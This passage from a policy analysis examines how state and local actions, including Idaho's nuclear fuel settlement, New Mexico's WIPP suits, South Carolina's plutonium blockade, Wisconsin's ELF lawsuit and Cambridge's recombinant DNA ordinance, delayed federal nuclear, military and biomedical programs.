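The figure of 1,135 comes from a state summary titled *1995 Settlement Agreement*. The settlement's text lists 575 Navy shipments, about 497 truckloads of Energy Department fuel and up to 61 shipments from foreign research reactors, which add up to 1,133. The difference of two may be due to rounding, since the 497 is approximate. The total leaves out as many as 244 shipments from Fort St. Vrain, which could come only for treatment, and only after a storage site outside Idaho had begun accepting spent fuel from Idaho. The settlement allowed 110 tons of fuel, a third less than the 165 tons in the federal proposal.

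The Energy Department estimated that the work in the agreement would cost about $200 million more than it had budgeted over five years. It promised another $30 million for eastern Idaho's economy and other agreed purposes. Much of the $200 million was for treating and storing waste that the government would have had to deal with eventually, so the dispute did not cause all of that spending.

Opponents of the settlement tried to recall Batt and failed. They then put a measure on the ballot to cancel the agreement and require voters' approval for new shipments of radioactive waste. Idahoans rejected the measure by nearly two to one.

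### The agreement since 1995

Idaho has since used the agreement mainly against the Energy Department's civilian research. A 2011 memorandum made an exception to the general ban on commercial power-plant fuel, allowing small quantities into the laboratory for testing. The next year the department missed a deadline for treating radioactive liquid waste, according to the Office of the Governor of Idaho (*Little and Wasden announce framework for U.S. Department of Energy to comply*, 2019), and the state blocked research shipments for years.

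In November 2019 Idaho agreed to let in about 100 pounds of fuel for experiments, but only after the Department of Energy showed that it could treat the 900,000 gallons of liquid waste. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the department still had not done so three months later. These losses affected nuclear energy research rather than the fleet. The settlement gave Idaho no right to punish the Navy for the department's missed cleanup deadlines.

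On April 29, 2025, the state and the department announced another waiver, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho, feds agree to waiver of 1995 settlement agreement on nuclear fuel* (2025). The waiver allowed Idaho National Laboratory to receive a container of fuel from a Virginia power plant and limited amounts from university reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreement waiver to enable INL to receive used fuel*. Researchers planned to use the Virginia fuel to study how long power plants can safely store their own fuel.

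The agreement, as amended, still calls for most of the spent fuel to leave by 2035, according to Exchange Monitor's *Idaho, DOE announce ‘targeted waiver’ of settlement agreement*. In 1995 the federal government expected to send the fuel to a permanent repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, but later canceled that project.

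## Weapons plants, nuclear waste and a submarine transmitter

In October 1988 Idaho's governor closed the state's border to radioactive waste, which left Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver, with nowhere to send its waste. Almost thirteen months later the plant stopped making plutonium parts for warheads, and it never resumed. The border closure may not have been what stopped production, because over the same months federal inspectors closed much of the plant for safety violations and the FBI raided it.

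### Dividing a delay among its causes

Large projects often face several obstacles at once, so a dispute with a state can last much longer than the measured delay it causes. Suppose a plant needs a federal license, a repaired pump and a state permit before it can open. The license arrives in month 10, the pump in month 12 and the permit in month 13. The owner waited 13 months for the permit, but without it the plant would have opened in month 12, so the permit cost one month. When obstacles run side by side like this,

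delay due to the state = actual opening date − date on which the last other obstacle ended,

or zero if the state's obstacle ended first.

The separate delays need not add up to the total. If the pump had also taken until month 13, neither a faster permit nor a faster repair would have helped on its own, so it is fairest to attribute the last month to both. Obstacles can also occur in sequence. If federal inspectors will not start until the state issues its permit, a month's delay in the permit also delays the inspection by a month. A state that holds up an early step can therefore delay an opening planned for years later.

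### Rocky Flats: a waste limit the plant never reached

Rocky Flats shaped plutonium into "pits", the triggers of nuclear weapons. The work contaminated gloves, tools and glassware with plutonium. Most of this "transuranic waste", as the Energy Department calls it, also contained solvents or other hazardous chemicals. Idaho had stored the waste since 1954, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1990). Time's *Playing Atomic NIMBY*, published soon after the border closed, reported that the plant was still filling nearly a boxcar a week. At that rate it would reach Colorado's storage limit, about 1,600 cubic yards, between March and May 1989.

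Colorado got its power over the waste from the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a federal hazardous waste law that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can let states enforce. Since November 1986 the state had regulated waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. Governor Roy Romer said he did not want to close Rocky Flats but was willing to. He softened his position after meeting with Governor Cecil Andrus of Idaho, the governor of New Mexico, and Energy Department officials.

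Andrus gave way first, agreeing in February 1989 to take two boxcars of waste a month for six months. He said Rocky Flats must not be forced to close "in the interest of national security," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andrus to Allow Limited Nuclear Waste Into Idaho*. He added that 12 more boxcars would make little difference to a site that already held hundreds of thousands of barrels. Federal officials had told him that a permanent repository in New Mexico would open by October. It did not, and he reimposed the ban in August. The Energy Department had formally accepted a limit of 1,601 cubic yards in a July 14 settlement with Colorado.

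The plant's safety problems were older than its waste problem. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) reports that the department had carried out three safety appraisals since 1986, which produced 230 recommendations. In October 1988, the month Idaho closed its border, government inspectors shut much of the plant. The FBI and the EPA raided it in 1989 over alleged environmental violations, according to a Department of Energy history. Rockwell, which ran the plant, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes, according to *Rocky Flats Plant*, an archived Wikipedia article.

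The department halted production on November 13, 1989, to count its plutonium and write new safety and management procedures. It expected to restart within a few months, but the new contractor, EG&G, found weaknesses in how the plant controlled its operations and recommended a later restart. GAO's *Plutonium Storage at Rocky Flats* (1994) reports that nobody had planned for a long stoppage, so workers left plutonium solutions in pipes, tanks and plastic bottles, where they later leaked. In February 1992 the President canceled the plant's production mission because the country was sharply reducing its nuclear arsenal.

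Colorado's limit did not stop production in 1989, but it might have done so later. In late January 1990 the plant held about 1,063 cubic yards of the regulated waste, a third less than the limit. Managers planned to halt production at 1,491 cubic yards to leave room for the waste that a shutdown would create. That left 428 cubic yards, or about six months of production at 70 cubic yards a month. GAO calculated that if the plant restarted in June 1990, it would have to stop again around the beginning of November.

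The plant had some workarounds. It had cut its waste from 361 cubic yards a month in fiscal year 1984 to 70 by December 1989, partly by postponing equipment cleaning. Staff had also begun retesting old drums, because the plant had counted some waste toward Colorado's limit that the limit did not cover. GAO estimated that retesting drums and searching old production records could gain about nine weeks. A supercompactor might have kept the plant running into fiscal year 1992, but nobody could say when it would be ready. The department had stopped installing it in August 1989 because a federal environmental assessment was required. The West German press at its center had been dropped in shipping and arrived rusted, with some wiring vandalized.

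Energy Secretary James Watkins was more optimistic, telling governors in early 1990 that he might not need their help again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rocky Flats Nuclear Wastes Cut by Half*. That was never tested, because the government stopped needing the plant before it was fit to restart. Idaho and Colorado therefore caused no measured delay in making warheads. GAO described safety as one of several reasons for the 1989 shutdown, so concern about waste storage may have played some part. But even if both states had accepted unlimited waste, the safety problems would still have kept the plant closed.

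### The repository that opened ten years late

The repository that Andrus was waiting for, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), is a mine about 2,000 feet down in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Salt under pressure flows slowly, so it should eventually close around the waste and seal it in. *WIPP Lessons for State and Local Officials Considering Hosting a Nuclear Waste Repository* (Bowen, Khan and Ponangi, 2025) recounts that local leaders sought the project in the early 1970s because potash mining was declining. An official at the time thought a pilot facility could be ready by about 1980.

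By 1988 WIPP seemed nearly ready, and the Energy Department planned to open it that October, but the first waste did not arrive until March 26, 1999. The ten and a half years of delay can be divided according to what was preventing the opening at each point.

| Period | Months | What kept WIPP closed |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 to November 1991 | 38 | Technical problems, unmet environmental rules and the lack of a federal land law |
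| November 1991 to October 1992 | 11 | New Mexico's injunction and the lack of a federal land law |
| October 1992 to May 1998 | 67 | Federal standards and certification |
| May to June 1998 | 1 | Preparations for the first shipment |
| June 1998 to March 1999 | 9 | New Mexico's review of the waste and its lawsuit |

In the first period the technical and legal obstacles overlapped. Salt water was seeping into the mine, the waste gave off gas, and the rock was moving in ways that raised safety doubts. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1991) found that from 1981 through 1988 the department concentrated on construction and failed to consider environmental compliance. WIPP also stood on public land that the Interior Department had lent for construction only, on the condition that no radioactive material came in. Congress had been considering bills to transfer the land permanently since 1987 but had not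 passed one. WIPP could not have opened in 1988 without both a land transfer and a solution to the mine's technical problems.

New Mexico had little to do with those 38 months. Its legislature had exempted WIPP from the state's hazardous waste law and did not repeal the exemption until February 1989, after the department had missed its opening date for the plant.

In January 1991 the Interior Department tried to bypass Congress by issuing an order that let the Energy Department bring in waste for underground tests, on the understanding that workers could take it out again. Watkins announced in October that the tests would begin within a week. New Mexico's attorney general, Tom Udall, sued, and Texas, three members of Congress and four environmental groups joined the case. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction on November 26 and made it permanent in January 1992.

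The D.C. Circuit upheld the injunction that July in *State of New Mexico, et al. v. James D. Watkins* (1992). Federal land law let the Interior Department extend a loan of land only for its original purpose, which here was construction. The trial judge had also doubted that anyone could get the waste back out. In February 1991 a 1,200-ton block of salt had fallen in a room with the same dimensions as the one chosen for the tests. Engineers had since bolted the test room's roof, and a review panel expected it to last at least seven years. But a collapse onto the waste would have turned the tests into permanent disposal, which only Congress could authorize.

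The injunction blocked the tests for 11 months, until Congress passed a land law in October 1992, but it probably did not delay WIPP's opening. In October 1993 the Energy Department abandoned the underground tests in favor of laboratory work, and GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1994) reported that scientists and regulators generally thought the decision sound. The department had expected to load some of the test containers as late as mid-1995 and run each test for about five years, so the tests would have ended in 2000, after WIPP actually opened. The other plaintiffs might have obtained the same injunction without New Mexico.

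The federal government was responsible for the longest period. The 1992 law required the EPA to certify that WIPP would contain its waste. The agency issued its general standards in December 1993 and the specific criteria for WIPP in February 1996. The Energy Department applied for certification that October, and the EPA certified the site in May 1998. Udall challenged the criteria in court and lost in 1997, but the department had already applied by then, and there is no sign that the case slowed the EPA's review.

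Preempting state rules would not have removed the need for certification, because federal law required it. New Mexico arguably shares some blame for this period, since it had persuaded the Energy Department in the 1980s to accept future EPA standards, and its two senators wrote the bill that became the 1992 law. Their bill also brought the state $300 million, mostly for roads. But lobbying Congress for a stricter federal law is different from imposing a state one. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1995) concluded that the department had also contributed to the delay by putting construction, and then unnecessary tests, ahead of environmental compliance.

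New Mexico clearly caused the last nine months of delay. By 1998 the state was enforcing the federal hazardous waste law but had not yet issued WIPP's permit. The Energy Department decided to start with radioactive waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory that contained no hazardous chemicals and so needed no permit. It scheduled the first truck for June 19. The state's environment department questioned whether the waste was really free of chemicals, and Udall argued that the 1992 injunction still applied. The federal government agreed to wait for a hearing.

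State officials confirmed on December 2 that the waste was not chemically hazardous. In *New Mexico Ex Rel. Madrid v. Richardson* (1999), Judge John Garrett Penn of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on March 22 that his original injunction did not cover the shipment. The truck was ready three days later, but fog delayed it another 19 hours, according to the Department of Energy's *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*.

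Those nine months are about 7 percent of the total. Adding the 11 months of the injunction would raise New Mexico's share to 16 percent, but the canceled tests make the lower figure more accurate. Neither figure covers waste that did contain hazardous chemicals, which made up more than half of what WIPP was to receive. That waste had to wait until October 27, 1999, for the state's permit. Rocky Flats could not send any until it had passed a state audit the following March, according to a chronology by the Southwest Research and Information Center, which opposed the repository. But if New Mexico had not been enforcing the hazardous waste law, the EPA would have had to issue a permit, and it might not have been faster.

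The delay left waste in temporary storage in Idaho, Colorado and elsewhere, but it is hard to show that the delay affected any weapon. Rocky Flats had stopped production almost ten years before WIPP opened. Penn was not convinced that a short delay in the first shipment would expose anyone to harm.

### South Carolina's blockade and its later lawsuits

After production ended, Rocky Flats still held plutonium, and the Energy Department wanted to move it to the Savannah River Site, a nuclear weapons complex in South Carolina. The department originally planned to seal some of the plutonium in glass or ceramic and turn the rest into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for power reactors. In April 2002 it canceled the plan to seal the plutonium, put the MOX plan under further study and decided to store the plutonium at Savannah River anyway. Governor Jim Hodges feared it would never leave the state.

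Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham told Hodges in an April 15 letter that shipments had to start by about May 15 for Rocky Flats to close in 2006, the Arms Control Association reported. Hodges sued on May 1, arguing that the department had not properly studied the environmental effects. He had also announced he would use a blockade if necessary, and the state's website publicized the plan. He lost the lawsuit on June 13. His lawyer told the judge that Hodges did not plan to break any law, so the judge did not rule on the blockade.

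Governor Hodges then issued *Executive Order No. 2002-14* (2002) against the shipments, warning that terrorists could use plutonium in a "dirty bomb", an explosive that scatters radioactive material. The department went back to court on June 17. The next day Hodges conceded that he had no legal or factual argument to offer, and the judge permanently barred him from interfering. In *Abraham v. Hodges* (2002), Judge Currie of the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina wrote that an 1819 Supreme Court decision easily resolved the case. Hodges had cited Idaho's victory in the case over the Navy's fuel but left out the earlier ruling in that case against Andrus's roadblock.

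On June 20, an appeals court refused to stop the shipments, and the department said they could begin that Saturday, June 22, according to AccessWDUN's *Hodges appeal to stop shipments denied; court speeds up case* (2002). That was about five and a half weeks after Abraham's target. Hodges may not have caused all of the delay, since by June the department was telling the court that shipments would start no earlier than June 15. If it had moved the date for its own reasons, he delayed the shipments by a week. Rocky Flats still completed its cleanup in 2006, as planned.

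Congress gave Hodges part of what he had failed to win in court. A defense law signed that December required the department to remove plutonium from South Carolina and pay the state if it missed its targets for making MOX fuel. In its Supreme Court brief in *Hodges v. Abraham*, the Department of Justice pointed out that Hodges had earlier rejected a settlement that tied storage of the plutonium to its disposal.

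South Carolina's later suits tried to make the federal government finish its work. The state sued in 2016 after the department missed its targets. In *South Carolina v. United States* (2018), the Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld an order to remove one metric ton of plutonium within two years. The department gave up on the unfinished MOX plant in 2018, and the state sued to continue the project. In January 2019, the same court held that the state lacked standing, a legally sufficient stake in the matter, as JURIST's *Fourth Circuit says South Carolina lacks standing to sue over termination* (2019) reported.

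The two sides settled in August 2020. The federal government paid South Carolina $600 million and has until 2037 to remove the remaining 9.5 metric tons of plutonium. The South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Wilson Announces Largest Single Legal Settlement in South Carolina History* (2020) said the dispute had "threatened to paralyze the country's industrial complex", but it named no work that had stopped. Leone (2020), in *Energy Dept. to Pay $600M to Settle South Carolina Plutonium Lawsuit*, reported that the money would come from a Treasury fund for legal judgments rather than the Energy Department's budget, so the weapons program did not pay for the settlement.

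### A radio for submarines

The fourth program was a working military system. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submarine may have to slow down or come near the surface to receive messages, where an enemy can find it more easily. Extremely low frequency (ELF) waves reach several hundred feet down, but transmitting them requires a huge antenna. The Navy wanted to build one in northern Wisconsin and Michigan, where the bedrock was suitable.

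The first version, Project Sanguine, called in 1968 for more than a hundred buried transmitters and 6,000 miles of cable under 6,500 square miles of the two states, according to Michigan Technological University's *U. S. Navy Seafarer Program/Project ELF Collection*. Opponents sued in 1970 to stop a test site at Clam Lake, Wisconsin. ZNetwork's *Project ELF RIP*, an activist magazine article, says the Navy looked for a less contentious location, including in Texas, before returning with a smaller design. President Carter then reduced it again because of local opposition. The magazine had a motive to credit protesters, but the Navy did shrink the project. The final system had 84 miles of antenna, 56 in Michigan and 28 in Wisconsin.

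Wisconsin sued the Navy in 1983, and Marquette County, Michigan, joined the suit. They argued that new research on the health effects of ELF radiation required the Navy to update its environmental impact statement. On January 31, 1984, Judge Barbara Crabb agreed. Her injunction stopped construction in Michigan, improvements to the existing Wisconsin site and the supply of ELF receivers to submarines.

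In April Crabb refused to weigh national security against the environmental violation. Congress had applied the review requirement to every federal agency, including the Pentagon, and she thought a judge who made an exception for defense would be rewriting the law. According to a comment in the Environmental Law Reporter (1984), she thought a court could let a project continue if the agency could still correct its mistake before committing itself. The Navy's project did not meet that condition.

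The Seventh Circuit heard the case on June 11 and lifted the injunction two days later, before writing an opinion. In its order, *State of Wisconsin v. Weinberger* (1984), the court saw no "reason or justification for further delaying" a defense project that Congress had authorized and the President had ordered. The full opinion, issued in August, held that the health studies were not significant enough to require a new statement and that Crabb should have balanced the competing interests before stopping the work. The Navy would therefore have won on the first ground even if the project had been civilian.

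The injunction lasted 134 days. The transmitter became fully operational in October 1989, according to Microwave News, more than five years after the appeals court ruled. If the stopped work was on the critical path and the Navy never made up the time, the lawsuit delayed the system by the full 134 days. If the receivers or the Michigan antenna had slack in their schedules, the delay was shorter. A published construction schedule from 1983 would settle the question, but none seems to be available.

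Public opposition before the lawsuit probably hindered the Navy much more than the lawsuit did, though not through regulation. Twenty-one years passed between the first proposal and full operation, and it is impossible to say how many of them the Navy spent redesigning the system to satisfy its neighbors. Opposition may also have made the system less able to survive an attack. Sanguine's transmitters were to be buried for protection, while the Wisconsin antenna that the Navy eventually used was strung overhead. Federal preemption of state law would not have helped, because a president decided to scale the project down.

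The table compares the four programs. The stoppages listed are the periods when state or local action held up work, so the resulting delays may be shorter than the stoppages.

| Program | State or local instrument | Length of stoppage | Other causes of delay | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky Flats | Idaho's border closure; Colorado's waste limit | No halt in production traced to either | Safety violations, a criminal investigation, cuts to the arsenal | Production stopped in November 1989; President canceled it in 1992 |
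| WIPP | New Mexico's suits and waste review | 11 months for tests; 9 months for the first shipment | Technical problems, late land law, federal certification | Opened in March 1999 |
| Plutonium shipments to South Carolina | Lawsuit and threatened blockade | At most about five and a half weeks | Possibly the department's own scheduling | Rocky Flats closed on time in 2006; South Carolina received $600 million in the 2020 settlement |
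| Navy ELF transmitter | Suit by Wisconsin and Marquette County over environmental review | 19 weeks | Public opposition and repeated redesign | Fully operational in October 1989 |

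## Biology: predicted losses and what followed

The Navy's forecast of harm in Idaho is hard to check because the dispute ended before most of the harm was expected to occur. Scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made a similar forecast about genetic research in 1976. The city has regulated that research for most of the half century since, which is long enough to see whether the researchers left.

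### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA at chosen points with one kind of enzyme and join the pieces with another. A researcher could make recombinant DNA by attaching an animal gene to a small loop of bacterial DNA, then put the loop into a bacterium. The bacterium would copy the gene every time it divided and might also make the protein the gene encodes. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen moved DNA between species this way in 1973, according to *Drawing on the Past to Shape the Future of Synthetic Yeast Research*. Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium might produce a toxin or carry a cancer virus, and escape the laboratory.

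In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, issued safety guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. Harvard was planning a $380,000 laboratory at the P3 level, for experiments of moderate risk. Several Harvard biologists objected, a local weekly ran a story, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings. On July 7 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, though it is often described as a ban on all recombinant DNA research. Harvard and MIT complied, and later agreed to another three months.

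The city manager then appointed a review board of residents and deliberately left out biologists, who were already divided. The board, which one member compared to a jury, heard experts from both sides for four months and recommended allowing P3 research with extra safeguards.

The council adopted the board's recommendations 9–0 on February 7, 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required everyone in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, which otherwise bound only researchers with federal money. It also added some local requirements:

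- Each institution had to write a safety manual, train its laboratory staff and put a community representative on its biohazards committee.
- P3 experiments had to use organisms that NIH had certified as unlikely to spread outside the laboratory.
- Institutions had to test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect them in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses.
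- A new city committee reviewed every research proposal and could inspect laboratories.
- Nobody could do experiments that needed more than P3 containment.

Violations cost $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

### Whether the researchers left

In December 1976, while the moratorium was still in force, the MIT biologist and Nobel laureate David Baltimore predicted that many top researchers would leave Cambridge unless the council lifted it. The chairman of Harvard's biology department said he knew of nobody who would leave (McGinn 1976, *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban*). Other scientists were more worried that cities elsewhere would copy Cambridge. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University warned that different guidelines in different cities would lead to "chaos, confusion, and ultimately to hypocrisy".

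The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reviewed the episode in *The Regulatory Environment for Science* (1986), nine years after the ordinance passed. The report concluded that the moratorium had postponed no work, because Harvard's laboratory was not due to open until the spring of 1977. It also found that 13 communities had passed recombinant DNA laws by then and that none had placed undue burdens on research. But its account drew largely on work by Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University professor who had sat on the Cambridge review board and so had some stake in the conclusions.

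The moratorium that began in July 1976 stopped at least one project. Tom Maniatis, a Harvard biologist, had made a DNA copy of a rabbit gene and was about to clone it in bacteria. "We had everything ready, and we couldn't do anything," he recalled in the Lasker Foundation's *Following a Different Track*. James Watson offered him space at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and he produced the clones there before the end of the year, so the moratorium delayed him by at most about six months.

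Maniatis was away from Cambridge for longer than his experiment was delayed. When he moved to the California Institute of Technology in 1977, the city had already lifted the moratorium, but Harvard still had no suitable laboratory for him. At Caltech, he and his colleagues built collections of cloned DNA that covered the whole human genome. He decided to return to Harvard in 1980, partly because NIH had relaxed its containment rules.

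The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reported in November 1978 that Harvard's laboratory was still unfinished, about a year and a half after the date the Office of Technology Assessment had relied on. The moratorium is not an obvious cause of the delay, because Harvard kept building during it. In the meantime, the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert used MIT's P3 laboratory, where his group made bacteria produce a form of rat insulin in July 1978.

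Human insulin work required stricter containment, so Gilbert took his group to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment. They worked there for a month and failed, and The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributed the failure to a contaminated tube. The historian Robin Scheffler writes that Gilbert feared delays from Cambridge's rules, and the ordinance did forbid P4 work. But according to the Crimson, stricter American regulations meant the experiment was possible only in Britain. Even without the ordinance, Gilbert could not have done the experiment at Harvard, which was building only a P3 laboratory.

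The clearest evidence of the ordinance's own effect is a letter Baltimore wrote to MIT's provost after the ordinance passed. He said that some research he wanted to do was legal under the NIH guidelines but forbidden in Cambridge, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). It is not clear how long those experiments had to wait or whether someone did them elsewhere. Baltimore's forecast of an exodus was wrong, but the city did delay a few researchers' work.

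Very little of this early work was military. Federal science agencies, rather than the Pentagon, paid for Harvard's laboratory and the research planned for it. Unlike the nerve agent tests that the city stopped in 1985, this research is not known to have been needed for any weapon or protective equipment. The recombinant DNA dispute is therefore useful mainly for judging predictions that regulation will drive researchers away.

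### Biogen's choice and the Genetics Institute's search

Companies could move more easily than universities. Biogen, a Swiss company whose founders included Gilbert, decided in January 1980 to open an American laboratory. One of its investors warned that Cambridge's biohazards committee would limit its work. In internal documents that Scheffler found, Biogen's American scientific advisers insisted that being close to MIT or Harvard was "of key importance". The company found no suitable site in neighboring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden were uneasy about its plans. A Biogen vice president acknowledged that Cambridge had stricter rules than other places but preferred the city because the political fight there was over.

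Biogen's inquiry also revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its own ordinance in 1978. The company helped the city write a new version rather than exploit the mistake, and the council passed it in April 1981. The new ordinance required permits for companies as well as universities, with a separate permit for cultures larger than 10 liters. It banned the deliberate release of altered organisms into drains or the air. Biogen accepted inspections and the cost of complying, but it objected to renewing its permit every year because a refusal could close a laboratory on which it had spent millions. The city agreed to an annual inspection instead. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the city's deliberations did not delay any of Biogen's research.

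The arrangement survived an accident in June 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically altered bacteria down a sink. The company was seeking approval for a pilot factory at the time. City officials questioned Biogen's president, but the factory opened a year later.

The Genetics Institute, a company founded by the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, first tried to open in a city without rules. In late 1980 it chose a former silversmith's building in Somerville. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and the aldermen were unwilling to issue a permit and seemed ready to consider banning the technique altogether. The company gave up on the site in early 1981, before a final decision. It then tried Boston, which also had no ordinance, and met organized opposition in the Mission Hill neighborhood. Boston eventually passed rules much like Cambridge's, and the company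 opened a laboratory there. But the site had no room for manufacturing, so the company moved to Cambridge in 1982.

For these two companies, the unregulated cities nearby were riskier than the regulated one. A city without an ordinance could still refuse a permit or write a new rule while a company waited, and young companies had to show investors progress quickly.

### Did the rules attract the industry?

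Cambridge is now one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. The City of Cambridge's *Top 25 Employer List for 2012* (2013) included seven drug companies and biological research institutes, with over 9,000 employees. The *Top 25 Employer List for 2017* (2017) had nine, with over 11,000, and the 2019 list had eight, with over 12,600. The 2022 list, which counted only companies, had nine, including Biogen.

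These figures leave out every company too small for the list. The Kendall Square Association's *Kendall Impact Report* gives a figure of more than 35,000 life-science jobs in the neighborhood around MIT alone, although the association promotes the area and may define the industry broadly. Boston's planning agency, the BPDA, counted 96,064 life-science workers across Massachusetts in mid-2020, up 42 percent since 2010. They held 3.1 percent of the state's jobs, compared with 1 percent nationally.

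Many people in Cambridge credit the ordinance with this growth. Cambridge Day wrote in 2026 that the debate 50 years earlier had "led to the biotech boom in Kendall Square". GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) said the first hearing paved the way for the industry. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Is the City of Cambridge's Largest Employer*, industry leaders have made the same argument. The growth shows that the ordinance did not drive biotechnology out, but the industry might have grown as much or more without it.

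Scheffler makes a more careful case, based on how companies financed their laboratories. Venture capitalists would pay for scientists but not for buildings, so a biotechnology company usually needed a bank loan to build a laboratory. Banks wanted assurance that neighbors would not close the laboratory before the company repaid the loan. Lenders and landlords asked Cambridge's committee for proof that a company had passed the city's review, and a state trade group later urged other towns to adopt similar ordinances. By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA.

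But the universities probably mattered more than the rules. Biogen's advisers already wanted to be near MIT or Harvard before anyone compared local ordinances, and the Genetics Institute's founders wanted a site within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transit. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), an article about Scheffler's research, also lists the region's universities as a reason companies came. The rules seem to have helped Cambridge compete with Somerville and Boston for companies that already wanted to be in the area.

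Companies may also have tolerated the ordinance because it required little that was new. University laboratories already had to follow the NIH guidelines, so companies that hired their scientists would have found most of the requirements familiar. A rule that departed further from federal practice could have had a very different effect. Even in 1990, when the industry was well established, two thirds of the Massachusetts companies in one survey worried that local regulations would be an obstacle.

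California's experience also weakens the claim that biotechnology needed local regulation. Genentech, an early biotechnology company, chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared other communities would demand new rules. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighboring Emeryville to avoid regulation. When Emeryville passed rules anyway, Cetus stayed and hoped the city would not enforce them. New companies multiplied around both San Francisco and Boston, and in 1982 the New York Times attributed California's faster early growth to its looser rules.

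A better test would match cities that had similar university research and venture capital before 1976, some with an ordinance and some without, and count the new companies in each. It should also record how long each company waited for permission to open, since the supposed advantage of rules is predictability. Comparing growth before and after the 90 Massachusetts communities adopted their ordinances, which they did at different times, may not isolate the ordinances' effect. Many of these communities adopted ordinances because they wanted biotechnology companies, and they may have improved their zoning or sewers for the same reason, which could also explain later growth.

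### Boston's biodefense laboratory

A later dispute in Boston involved national security more directly. After 2001 the federal government paid for laboratories to study diseases that terrorists might spread. One was Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories, a $178 million building in the densely populated South End. The university described it as part of a national network working on tests, vaccines and treatments for infectious diseases, whether natural or deliberately introduced. Some of its rooms meet biosafety level 4, the highest standard, which lets scientists handle viruses such as Ebola.

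NIH gave final approval for the building in February 2006, and construction began in March. Residents sued in May, and the university and NIH agreed to a second, much broader environmental study (Miller, *Boston biolab plan will be reassessed*). In October, federal district judge Patti Saris refused to halt construction or federal funding while the study continued. The university still expected to open the laboratory in the fall of 2008 (Jahnke 2006, *Court Ruling Says Biosafety Lab Construction May Continue*).

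The last approval for biosafety level 4 research came in December 2017, about nine years late. Federal agencies, judges and the city all contributed to the delay, and their reviews overlapped.

Boston requires its own permit for Biosafety Level 4 research. A March 2015 memo to a city official, *NEIDL Biosafety Level 4 Permit Application* (Farland, 2015), stated that the university had applied more than a year earlier and that the city's biosafety committee had reviewed 18 documents in eleven meetings. Meanwhile, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) conducted a separate review that took more than two years. The CDC approved the work in December 2016, according to Boston University's *Boston Public Health Commission to Consider NEIDL Research Request Tonight*. The city approved it a year later, and the laboratory's director called the city's approval "the last hurdle"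 in BU Today's *NEIDL BSL-4 Lab Gets Green Light* (2017).

The city therefore reviewed the application for nearly four years, but for most of that time the laboratory could not have begun level 4 work anyway. Only the last year of delay is clearly due to the city, and even that assumes the city could have finished before the CDC did. If city officials were waiting for the CDC's findings, the federal review caused some of that year's delay.

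Most of the earlier delay came while federal environmental review and lawsuits were unresolved. Local residents helped bring about the broader study, but the federal government was responsible for it. Saris eventually found the laboratory's risks extremely low and let the opening proceed. Higher Ed Dive reported that residents also had a suit pending in state court at the time. It is hard to tell how much time the state suit added, because the city's review was still to come and scientists were already studying less dangerous germs in the building. A shortage of federal construction money is a less likely cause of the delay, since Saris had refused to cut off the funding in 2006.

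Political opposition may have made every reviewer more cautious. In 2014, nearly 100 local organizations and prominent individuals told the mayor they firmly opposed level 4 research in Boston, according to *Senior Science Fellow Dr. Lynn C. Klotz's letter to the Boston Globe* (2017). By then, neighbors had been fighting the laboratory for about a decade.

The delay left an expensive laboratory partly unused, but other laboratories could do the same kind of research. Boston's was the country's tenth at level 4, according to the Boston Business Journal's *BU Infectious Disease Lab gets Clearance to Work with Ebola, Marburg Viruses* (2017). The delay included the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, when more space for work on the live virus might have been valuable. Whether the delay held back a vaccine or treatment depends on how full the other laboratories were. Their waiting lists,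 or a grant that NIH postponed because no level 4 laboratory was free, would be much better evidence of such a loss than the nine years Boston's rooms stood idle.

### Florida's ban on risky pathogen research

Boston made scientists wait for permission, but in 2023 Florida banned a whole category of research. Governor Ron DeSantis's office announced the ban in *Permanent Protections for Floridians from the “Biomedical Security State”* (2023), describing it as a ban on "gain of function" research. The term usually means altering a virus or bacterium so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Scientists may do this to learn which natural mutations to watch for, or to test a vaccine against a threat that does not yet exist, but an accident with the altered organism could start an epidemic.

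The Florida law bans work with a reasonable likelihood of producing an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", as well as work that a federal or state agency has found to produce one (Florida Senate, 2023). The state health department can ask a court to stop violations. Researchers applying for state or local money must disclose whether their work meets the definition, but the prohibition applies regardless of who funds the work.

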